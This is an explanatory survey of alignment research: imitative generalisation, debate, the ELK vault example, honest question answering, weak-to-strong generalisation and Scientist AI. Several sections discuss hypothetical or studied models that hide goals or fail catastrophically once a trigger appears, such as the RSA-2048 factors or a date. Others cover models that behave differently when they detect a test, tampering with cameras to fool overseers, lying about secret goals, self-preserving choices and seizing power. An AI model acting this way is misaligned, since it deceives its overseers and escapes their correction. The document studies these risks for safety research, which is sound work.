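*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research from 2019, explains how cross-examination stops debaters from exploiting ambiguous claims, which were hard to avoid in arguments of only 250 characters. The opponent can question several copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. A dishonest debater must therefore either settle the details of its argument in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed argument to attack, or risk giving inconsistent answers that the opponent can quote to the judge.

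If z is just the weights of a network, as Irving expected, overseers have no separate text to rate. The model produces statements when asked, and overseers check those statements by questioning it. This looks like cross-examination, which is why Irving thought the two methods might be the same. After writing the notes, he no longer quite believed they were.

His doubt came from imagining a ring of statements so long that only part of it fits into any one debate. If the answer to a question depends on normalisation, the requirement that the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to one, a debater can claim a high probability for whichever part of the ring is under discussion. Irving called this "lie via normalization". Suppose a dog belongs to exactly one of 1,000 breeds, and the debater gives each breed a probability of 0.1 whenever someone asks about it. The probabilities of all the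 breeds add up to 100, but a debate about five breeds doesn't reveal the error, because those five probabilities add up to only 0.5.

Imitative generalisation would have to estimate this total because it needs a probability for z as a whole. Irving suggested sampling statements from around the ring and lowering the probabilities if they were consistently too high. In the example, a random sample of 50 breeds would give an average of 0.1, and multiplying by 1,000 would reveal the error. A debater who exaggerated the probabilities for only five breeds would be harder to catch, since a sample of 50 would miss all five about 77% of the time.

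Irving's other example came from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and higher minimum wages make sense only if it does not. A model could then contradict itself by supporting stimulus in one conversation and higher minimum wages in another. If both questions came up in the same debate, an opponent could return to the point where the two lines of argument separated and ask how supply responds. Ordinary cross-examination does not compare separate debates. Irving thought imitative generalisation would add a way to search possible conversations for such inconsistencies.

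Evan Hubinger proposed extending cross-examination to do this. In what he called "cross-examination of the zeroth debater", an opponent can cross-examine the model as it was before it received the current question, and quote the answers it would have given to any other question. This would expose the contradiction about supply, as well as the debater who gives every breed a probability of 0.1, because 11 of those quoted probabilities add up to more than one.

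If there were a million alternatives and the debater gave each a probability of 0.00001, the total would be 10, but an opponent would need more than 100,000 quotations to show that it exceeded one. The judge would have to trust an estimate from a sample, as in Irving's proposal. Hubinger acknowledged a similar limit in his related scheme, AI safety via market making, in which one model predicts what a person will believe after hearing another model's arguments. The scheme doesn't correct inconsistencies in the predictions that are too spread out to show to a person. He saw this as close to the n-way assumption, because both rely on a person being able to understand a complicated set of probabilities from limited information.

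### How far to trust human priors

The method assumes that people's judgements of plausibility are useful. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had given feedback on Barnes's restatement, objected that people are really bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements. He considered this the main reason people need science. He also had no idea how to assign a prior to many large claims together, even in theory, because the claims can interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

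Barnes agreed that people are not necessarily good at judging how plausible a large body of instructions is, but replied that no better prior is available than the best one an amplified person can give. If amplified overseers thought a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could use it, so in theory this approach should do at least as well as ordinary training. However, this requires them to recognise when the network's prior is better, and even the best available prior may be poor.

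Barnes argued that science improves beliefs mostly by collecting data, not by changing priors. Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, so scientists still need a prior to prefer the simple and elegant ones. This is a good answer where more data can be collected. Before Newton, people might have found it implausible that the same force moves the moon and a falling apple, but observations could change their minds. However, the human prior matters most for questions in D′, which have no recorded answers. If people's sense of plausibility is wrong about these questions, there may be no experiment that can correct it.

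Barnes's reply about large sets of claims was that overseers do not need to calculate the prior. They only need to judge whether a change to z makes it more or less plausible. Suppose a change replaces statement a with statement b and leaves the rest of z, called r, as it was. Then

prior(new z) / prior(old z) = P(b | r) / P(a | r).

The probability of r, the other 999 statements, cancels out, so nobody has to work out whether they are all true. If a and b are two descriptions of a husky's coat and nothing else in z is about coats, a person can compare them directly. Barnes was unsure how serious the remaining difficulty would be in practice. In April 2021 she told AXRP that researchers did not yet have a version of the whole scheme that seemed likely to work, and that one of the changes needed to make it practical might break it.

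The comparison still depends on r. In the die example, suppose z contains {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}, and someone proposes replacing {1,4} with {2,3}. The new statement is exactly as probable as the old one, both alone and together with either of the others, but the change lowers the probability of z from 1/4 to 0. Overseers would notice this drop only if they considered all three statements at once.

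Small errors can also build up over a long search. If people overrate each of 1,000 changes by 1%, the final z will look about 21,000 times more plausible than it should. The errors are unlikely to cancel out, because the search is more likely to keep changes that people overrate than changes they underrate. Developers could test for this by asking people to judge a series of changes that ends back at the original text. The plausibility ratios for the steps should multiply to one, so any other result would show that the judgements were inconsistent.

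## Training the final model on the overseers' answers

Once the search has found z*, overseers use it to answer a random sample of questions from D′, and a network learns to imitate their answers. A reader of Christiano's original post asked whether this only postpones the problem, because the network still uses its own strange prior to predict people. Christiano replied that developers can draw as many questions from D′ as they want, and that neural networks "are fine in that regime". By then, people have already generalised from D to D′, and if the network looks for snow, training on any huskies on grass in the sample will correct it.

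The network's prior still has some influence. The commenter wangscarpet pointed out that two networks with different architectures, trained on the same sample, would almost surely disagree about some of the remaining questions. Evan Hubinger made the more general point that many rules fit any sample perfectly and differ everywhere else, so a network does well on new questions only if its prior favours sensible rules. But when the new questions come from the same pool as the sample, developers can measure how well the network does.

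### What the guarantee covers

Suppose developers set aside n of the overseers' answers at random and never train on them. They score the final model's disagreement with each one from 0 to 1. Call the average score ê, and call the average over the whole pool e. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|e − ê| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.014. If the model disagrees with overseers on 2% of the answers set aside, its disagreement over the pool is very likely below 3.4%. This holds regardless of the network's prior or how it arrives at its answers, provided that all the questions come from the same pool.

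The bound measures how closely the model agrees with overseers who hold z*, not whether its answers are true. If z* describes malamutes wrongly, a good final model will reproduce the mistake. An average can also hide a concentrated failure. If one breed makes up 1% of the pool and the model gets every photograph of it wrong, the average error rises by only 0.01. The bound also doesn't limit the harm from a single answer, which matters far more for advice on running a power station than for identifying dog breeds.

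### A failure too rare to appear in training

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, raised this last problem in the comments on Christiano's post. Suppose the model trains on N answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. It cannot tell training from use, but it could give a catastrophic answer to any question with probability 1/(10N). Its chance of getting through training without one is

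(1 − 1/(10N))^N ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90,

and its chance of giving at least one during use is

1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N) ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63.

Both happen together about 57% of the time. A larger N doesn't help if use grows in proportion.

A model trying to cause a catastrophe could do better than this. At a failure rate of 0.24/N, it would have a 79% chance of getting through training and a 91% chance of failing at least once during use, for a combined chance of 72%. It can't do better without some way of telling training from use. If developers used it on only N questions instead of 10N, its best combined chance would fall to 25%.

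Training does little to remove a policy that gives catastrophic answers a small probability. With 10,000 training questions, giving a catastrophic answer a probability of 1/100,000 raises the usual training loss by only about 0.00001 per question, or 0.1 in total.

Testing alone can't rule out such failures either. After N answers without a failure, developers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N, and a rate just under that would produce almost 30 failures in 10N uses. To be equally confident that the chance of any failure in those uses is below 1%, they would need about 3,000N answers without a failure. That is 300 times the number of questions they wanted the model to answer, so it would be far less work for people to answer them all.

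Christiano agreed that the procedure only bounds average quality and that developers need some other way to deal with failures too rare to appear in training. But he argued that without z*, overseers could not tell a good answer on D′ from a bad one, so looking for rare failures would be pointless, and even the model's average behaviour might be wrong. With z*, they can recognise a bad answer once somebody finds it, so he saw the remaining problem as one of robustness. Hubinger agreed with Kokotajlo that, with finite data, training could still produce a deceptive model that fails a small fraction of the time.

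### Looking for rare failures

Christiano hoped that some generalisation of adversarial training could solve the robustness problem. In adversarial training, people or models search for inputs that make a network fail, and developers then train the network on those inputs. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a 2022 paper, tested this on a classifier that filtered a model's outputs. The training roughly doubled the time contractors took to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes when they had a tool to help them and from 20 to 44 minutes when they didn't. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary inputs.

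Developers can also estimate how common a failure is before it happens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's response to it shows a particular behaviour. A query that the model almost always refuses may still produce dangerous instructions once in a thousand attempts. If the n queries in use have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

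1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Most of this risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. The researchers took the ten highest probabilities in a small test, transformed them, fitted a line, and extended it to predict the worst query in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

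The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which is true for the final model if D′ is a fixed pool. The method could also expose Kokotajlo's policy in its simplest form. If every question has a 1/(10N) chance of getting a catastrophic answer, developers who know which answer to look for can read that probability from the model's output without waiting for the answer to appear. But the model could instead fail only on photographs with some rare arrangement of pixels. Its failure probability would then be near zero on almost every question in the test, so developers would have nothing to extrapolate from.

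*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. If a failure has probability p, N direct samples contain N × p failures on average, so a one-in-a-million failure will probably not appear in 10,000 samples. The staged method first finds prompts that produce somewhat bad behaviour, then searches near those for worse behaviour, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. For example, six stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. The paper uses this method to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. Such behaviour comes in degrees, so milder cases can guide the search towards worse ones. There would be no intermediate stages to search if a model behaved perfectly until it received one particular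 signal.

### When the pool changes

D′ is a fixed pool only if developers have all its questions before they draw the sample. An archive of photographs meets this condition. But in Christiano's example, D holds forecasts from the past few years and D′ holds questions about the years ahead. Some of the questions people will want to ask don't exist yet. He acknowledged that the distribution will change between training and use, but had described a fixed pool to make the remaining problem clear.

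Some changes, such as photographs from a new camera, are harmless, but others could act as a signal that triggers bad behaviour. In one of Christiano's examples, a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Nobody has been able to factor this number, so even a tester who understood the model perfectly could not produce the input that makes it fail.

Rohin Shah applied this to imitative generalisation. Suppose D records daily cases in an epidemic, and z* contains a formula under which new cases grow by about 10% a day. The final model could apply the formula as long as RSA-2048 remained unfactored, and so get every training answer right. Once someone factored RSA-2048, the model would predict a billion cases so that everyone hid at home, and then take over. A real model could use a much simpler signal, such as a date or a reference to an event after its training.

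If no single answer can do much harm, developers can deal with such changes by retraining. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano considers a system that makes T decisions. Each can cost at most ρ, and developers can retrain on a decision's outcome before the system makes another k decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to the order of

ρk√T.

The average loss per decision then shrinks as 1/√T, so it would be ten times smaller over a million decisions than over 10,000. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Christiano offered only informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from them.

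This setting assumes that AI systems cannot corrupt the training process or seize resources before retraining corrects them, which rules out Kokotajlo's catastrophe. Christiano warned that even low-stakes decisions can be dangerous if people do not understand them, because things can get worse through thousands of small steps. A good guidebook should help overseers notice this. But retraining the final model on new answers does not update the guidebook z*. If it is out of date, overseers will keep passing on its mistakes until developers repeat the search with newer data.

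### Checking answers during use

In a 2020 reply to Christiano, Hubinger argued that the procedure's main safety benefit comes from people with z* being able to check any answer the final model gives, even to questions unlike those in its training, and not from identical distributions. If developers choose at random which answers to check, the checked answers give a fair estimate of the average quality of all the answers in use, even when the questions have changed since training.

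Shah objected that this was still the standard theorem about identical distributions, applied to the checked and unchecked answers. He thought Hubinger was describing a validation set, the held-out data that developers already use to test a model. By the end of the exchange they agreed on much of the substance. Training a model on the kind of question it will face makes it perform well, and testing it on that kind of question shows whether it is safe to rely on.

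Random checks limit the damage from a lasting change in behaviour. If developers check 1% of answers and the model starts failing on every question, it will give about 100 bad answers on average before a check catches one. But a single disastrous answer will go unchecked 99% of the time. Hubinger accepted that his proposal gives only average-case guarantees, though he thought strong average-case guarantees would be a big win. The checks also fail if the model can predict which answers people will look at, but he didn't think it would be hard to choose answers unpredictably.

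He also suggested a less laborious check, in which the model justifies its answer and overseers decide whether they would have reached the same answer with z*, without working it out from scratch. Shah noted that this assumes people are convinced only by true claims. Hubinger replied that debate already depends on a similar assumption. When z* is too long to read, this check would therefore have the same problem with obfuscated arguments that debate has.

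### A final model with aims of its own

A model rewarded for generalising as people do may still not generalise that way. Shah pointed out that a model might have the goal of gaining power and answer as people would only because doing so helped it reach that goal. Christiano saw the same danger in programs that predict well only while people are checking. Shah thought that techniques for dealing with such goals might also deal with unsafe priors, in which case developers might not need imitative generalisation.

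A model with hidden aims would have to recognise when people are testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models in the study represent test prompts and ordinary prompts differently. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart from the models' activations. At the best layer, it scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

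Some models also behave differently when they treat a prompt as a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that altering the activations of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to make it more aware of being tested reduced its rate of self-preserving choices from 56.7% to 39.9%. But suppressing that awareness left the rate almost unchanged. The rate should have risen if the model had been hiding its preferences during the original tests.

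A model's compliance can also depend on what kind of test it thinks it is taking. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests in a safety dataset 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated the request in its written reasoning as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of its limits. They then inserted one framing or the other into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of 11 insertions moved compliance in the expected direction.

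None of this shows that the models had hidden aims. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that strengthening features linked to sycophancy in GPT-OSS-20b raised the model's awareness of being tested about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming did. Sycophancy towards researchers may therefore lead a model to look for signs of a test.

Developers can remove many such signs by giving the final model the training questions, the checked questions and the rest in exactly the same format. Telling the model that it is in use may not be enough. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a particular marker when it detects a test. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but stating that the model was deployed had a much weaker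 effect, possibly because deployed models can also be tested.

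## Knowledge the instructions may leave out

Even if the search works, z* is readable and true, and the final model copies the overseers faithfully, the overseers may still lack some of what the source model knows. This is because the search chooses z only for its plausibility and its fit to D. A fact that does not help anyone predict an answer in D does not improve the fit, and including it makes z slightly less plausible, since each extra claim is one more that could be false.

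*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos look good to them. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera.

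Suppose D pairs footage and actions with what the camera showed afterwards, and the target question is whether the diamond is still in the vault. According to one candidate z, the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal after a certain sequence of actions. A second z adds that by then the camera is filming a picture and a thief has taken the real diamond. People predict the same footage with either z. If they give the added claim a probability of 0.9 (an invented figure), the fuller z scores about 0.1 lower, and more footage of the same kind won't change the gap. Overseers who use the shorter z will predict the video correctly and conclude that the diamond is safe.

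However, events off camera often leave traces. The picture might tear a week later, for example. If the fuller z gives the torn picture a probability of 0.5 and the shorter one gives it 0.01, a single such clip puts the fuller z ahead by 3.9 in log-likelihood, far more than the penalty for the added claim. Overseers could then apply what they had learned about torn pictures to intact ones. A large and varied D will therefore favour a z that describes much of what happens off camera. The z is most likely to leave out events that never affect any recorded answer, including the most skilful tampering. Fitting z to the source model's predictions would not help if those predictions are also videos.

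### Concepts with no human counterpart

Christiano and colleagues pointed out that if the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, its calculations must represent the tampering somehow. Instructions that predict equally well may have to represent it too, but people may not recognise it there.

They described imitative generalisation as a search over changes to a person's model of the world. The hope is that the search adds, say, a better account of transistors and leaves the concepts "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the model that predicts best uses neither concept. It might also keep the words but change their meanings, which is worse if nobody notices. Overseers could then use z to predict the video, but could not use it to work out where the diamond is.

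The human prior should count against such an alien z, but a large enough D can outweigh it, as with the snow rule.

Some mismatches are easy to resolve. If a predictor records what is at each point in space, a short program can search the points for the diamond and report whether it is in the vault. A predictor that forecasts events from principles of sociology, without representing any individual's beliefs, would be harder to translate. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches, in which the model relies on a tangle of correlations that nobody would call concepts. They did not claim that severe mismatches were likely, and thought language models might use mostly human concepts, but they wanted a method that would work whatever the predictor was like.

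### Making honesty cheaper to learn

Christiano had started work on the translation problem earlier that year. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, published in May 2021, returns to the choice between translating a model's knowledge into words and predicting what people would say. One approach, based on imitative generalisation, was to have a network learn only a model of the world and let human judgement choose the translation. Christiano still expected this to be part of the solution, but in this post he set it aside and looked for a way to change which of the two the network tends to learn.

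He illustrated the problem with made-up numbers, in which the part of a network that predicts human answers takes 1,000 bits to describe and a part that translates honestly takes 10,000. Both parts use the same model of the world. If the prior halves a network's probability for every extra bit, the dishonest network starts out 2^9,000 times more probable than the honest one.

His remedy was to train a network with both parts, called heads. The world model includes people who use language, so an honest head that specifies language repeats information the world model already contains. Training would therefore fix the two heads first, then fill in the description of people, keeping only descriptions for which the heads agree on a set of trusted answers. If only one in 2^10,000 possible descriptions of people has them using language correctly, this condition saves 10,000 bits.

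| Network | Bits needed besides the world model |
|---|---|
| Predicts human answers | 1,000 |
| Translates honestly | 10,000 |
| Has both heads, with no agreement condition | 11,000 |
| Has both heads, which must agree on trusted answers | 1,000 |

This only produces a tie. To break it, Christiano proposed adding some answers from a more careful labelling process, which would use extra recordings and AI assistants to catch the mistakes of ordinary labellers. A head that predicts ordinary labellers gets those answers wrong. If predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits, a network that relies on such predictions needs 1,000 more bits than one with an honest head. Christiano called the assumptions behind this calculation "somewhat-heroic" and doubted that the details would hold up.

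### When the two models of the world differ

About two weeks later, in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano described a case that his algorithm did not seem to handle. Let ω be the footage, s a possible history of the world in human terms, and O(s) the footage that this history would produce. P is a person's probability for each history, and primes mark the AI system's versions of the same things. The two ways to answer a question q are

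HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

With HumanAnswer, the system works out what a person would infer from the footage, whereas with IntendedAnswer it draws its own conclusions and uses a map, c, to convert them into human terms. If someone hacks the camera to show a cat, the intended answer is that the camera has been hacked, but HumanAnswer gives the same answer as it would for a real cat.

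The honest system has to specify c, and the dishonest one has to specify the human model of the world. Christiano thought the human model might well be simpler to specify. People may have learned that model by looking for simple accounts that predict well, in which case a search that favours simplicity will find it easily. Nothing similar guarantees that c is simple. He was not confident in this argument and wanted to test it on concrete examples.

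The map c also discards whatever has no human counterpart. If people had no concept of bacteria, a truthful answer in their terms would leave the bacteria out. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but later decided it was probably manageable, because events people cannot understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand. For example, tiny machines that slightly biased people's decisions would produce a suspicious pattern in events that should have been random. He therefore concentrated on corrupted observations.

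One of Christiano's suggestions was to return to imitative generalisation. Since c ends in human concepts, it might be possible to write c in a form people can read, perhaps together with a neural network, and to search for it as one would search for z. Another suggestion relied on a hacked camera being close to many situations in which the hacking is visible. The honest map changes little between these situations, but HumanAnswer switches from "there is a cat" to "the camera has been hacked". He could not turn either idea into an algorithm.

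### Hubinger's counterexamples

Evan Hubinger worked with Christiano on the two-headed scheme and published his analysis in July 2021 as *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He treated the problem as a contest in which a defender proposes a prior and an attacker looks for a dishonest model that the prior favours.

The agreement condition turned out to be too permissive. It lets a network save bits by imposing any condition that holds throughout the training data, so a dishonest network can use one other than agreement between its heads. For instance, it could require its world model to correctly predict one part of each input from the rest. This might determine most of the world model, including how people use language, and leave no bits to be saved by making the heads agree.

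Hubinger tried checking agreement on all possible inputs instead of the training data. People cannot be expected to answer every possible question correctly, so this version applies the check only to questions the modelled people should understand. A network can then pass the check by describing people who understand nothing, which Hubinger called the "rocks for brains" problem. It can also pass by describing people who avoid complicated situations. If nobody in the world model ever chooses to live for a million years, the network does not have to work out what such a person would say.

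He thought the first attack was essentially fatal to Christiano's version and that "rocks for brains" was essentially fatal to his own. One possible repair was to require agreement only on basic facts, if someone could define "basic" without referring to a model of a person. The scheme uses no human-readable instructions, though Hubinger mentioned imitative generalisation among the new training methods that made him optimistic.

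A commenter objected that many questions have no single honest answer. The question "How should I go about designing a chair?" has many true answers, and choosing a useful one requires knowing what the person values. Christiano replied that training should compare answers and penalise only those that are definitely worse. He thought other problems were very likely to make this whole family of approaches fail first.

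### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center published in December 2021, superseded the post on mismatched world models. It addresses the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In the vault example, a second network, called the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. The reporter could be a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has concluded, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the predicted video. The two do equally well on every question that people can answer correctly.

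The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* show one way to distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator. When two situations produce identical footage, the simulator gives the same answers for both, while the translator's answers can differ. Training might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more, but a reporter could also vary its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

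Christiano and colleagues first looked for training data that would expose the human simulator. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label the result. If they exploited a flaw in the camera's software, they would know about it even if the others missed it. A better simulator could defeat this strategy by checking for every flaw that any person might think of.

The next step was to give people AI assistants through amplification or debate. Christiano and colleagues assumed that these methods worked, and that the assistants therefore did science as well as their resources allowed and reported the results honestly. They still expected a gap between what the predictor and the assistants could learn. Ordinary training adjusts a network in whatever way improves its predictions, but assistants have to extend human knowledge in steps that people can follow. Training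 a system to explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more computation than training one only to predict its shape. If the assistants have roughly as much computation as the predictor, the predictor may learn things that they cannot. A reporter that gives the best-informed amplified person's answers would then pass every check and still miss tampering that exploits this extra knowledge.

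This counterexample assumes that a safe method must be competitive, and it is only a possibility. Christiano and colleagues allowed that there might be an argument that groups of people doing science could learn anything ordinary training can, but they did not know of one.

They next considered imitative generalisation because it would search for the best model of the world that the same budget could find, whether or not science would have reached it. They assumed its technical difficulties could be overcome and rejected it only because the model's concepts might not match people's. They thought people given an alien model might still work out what its parts meant, and that the right interpretation might "click into place". But that would take time, and a reporter trained on people's provisional interpretations could again learn to predict people instead of translating the model.

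They then considered penalties that might make training favour the direct translator even when the data did not.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A long description | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking | Translation gets longer as the predictor grows, but simulation does not |
| A lot of computation | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating people may be easy on the training questions |
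| Reliance on the last stages of prediction | A translator can answer once the theft is settled, before the final video exists | It may be clear early on that nobody will notice a theft, before it is clear whether one happens |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation fits only one predictor | A simulator can answer sensibly only when it recognises the predictor it expects |
| Inconsistency between situations | A simulator treats each video separately | A simulator can learn to pass the consistency checks |

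None of these worked in every case they could imagine, but they thought several were worth pursuing. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the worst case could be solved.

Christiano and colleagues kept imitative generalisation in their larger plan. They imagined an AI system trained to bake delicious cakes, which might eventually seize power to guarantee itself high ratings. To avoid building it, developers would use imitative generalisation and amplification to search for instructions that let assisted people bake equally good cakes. The best instructions might amount to "run this physics simulation", so developers would need a solution to ELK to connect the simulation with things people care about, such as whether anyone is alive. People could then score possible futures, and developers would train a new system on those scores. Christiano and colleagues believed that much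 of the difficulty lay in the ELK step.

### The bet that honesty generalises

None of this would be necessary if models trained to answer easy questions honestly also answered hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues took this possibility seriously, because a predictor has to understand a situation to predict it, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way for it to answer questions.

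Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised an experiment at OpenAI to test a version of this. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where "student" is the large model's performance after training on the weak labels and "ceiling" is its performance after training on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

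On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 recovered much less when predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, and no method worked consistently in every setting.

The large models may have had no easy way to copy their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warned that a future model would probably represent human behaviour well, which would make copying people much easier. Christiano was worried about this situation. The results therefore show that a strong model can do better than its teacher, but not that it will do so when copying the teacher is easy.

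GPT-4's training data also included much human writing at the skill level the experiment tried to elicit. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to elicit.

### Training without human labels

Removing the supervisor removes its mistakes. In 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which has a model label its own training data. It looks for the set of labels that maximises

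α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is high when the model can infer each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all express one concept. The penalty rules out trivial answers such as calling every statement true. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem cannot both be correct if they end in different numbers.

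The search typically starts with eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. Developers then train the model on the finished labels.

ICM did as well as training on correct labels for judging mathematical solutions and for spotting common misconceptions. It beat training on crowdsourced labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. It reached 80% accuracy at deciding which of two blog posts a man had written, a task where models are much better than people, while human annotators reached 60%. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training. On a standard benchmark, this model was right 75.0%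 of the time, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human-labelled production data.

ICM can only bring out concepts already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. This limit matters for the vault because "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" both give coherent sets of labels, and the objective does not specify which one to find. The blog result is encouraging because the model's labels were not limited to human-level guesses. But an author's gender is a familiar human concept, so the result provides little evidence about concepts that people lack.

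Other researchers have tested whether models can be made to reveal what they are hiding. In 2025, Anthropic reported on models it had trained to follow a secret rule or pursue a hidden goal and to lie about it when asked. Training the models to be honest in general, on data unrelated to the tests, worked best, which supports the idea that honesty can generalise. But models trained to lie for an experiment may lie differently from models that were not, so later work has used Qwen3, a family of Chinese models trained to censor sensitive subjects. These models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently retain some of what they suppress. In all these cases the researchers knew the truth and could score the answers, which nobody could do for undetectable tampering.

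### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, resembles imitative generalisation more closely than these methods do. One part would generate theories that explain a body of observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect uncertainty. The system is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. People could use it for research or to estimate whether an action proposed by another AI system would cause harm.

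Scientist AI and imitative generalisation both weight explanations by prior plausibility and fit to the data, then use those explanations to answer new questions. A commenter on an earlier version of Bengio's proposal linked to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* in March 2024. The main difference is that Scientist AI would favour theories with short descriptions and leave the reasoning to neural networks, whereas imitative generalisation relies on people to judge plausibility and make the predictions. Scientist AI would also average over many theories instead of choosing one z*.

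Nobody has to read the theories or apply them by hand, so Scientist AI could use theories far too complex for an overseer. But this also means that no human checks how its answers extend to new situations. A short theory of the camera footage may leave out the diamond, and a system that answers questions about diamonds still has to connect the word with something in its theory. Bengio's approach treats what people say as something else to explain, so "someone wrote that the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is safe" are separate claims. This addresses the confusion behind the human simulator, provided the system learns what the second claim means.

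The 2025 proposal was a research plan and did not include a trained system at the scale of leading models. That June, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the proposal.
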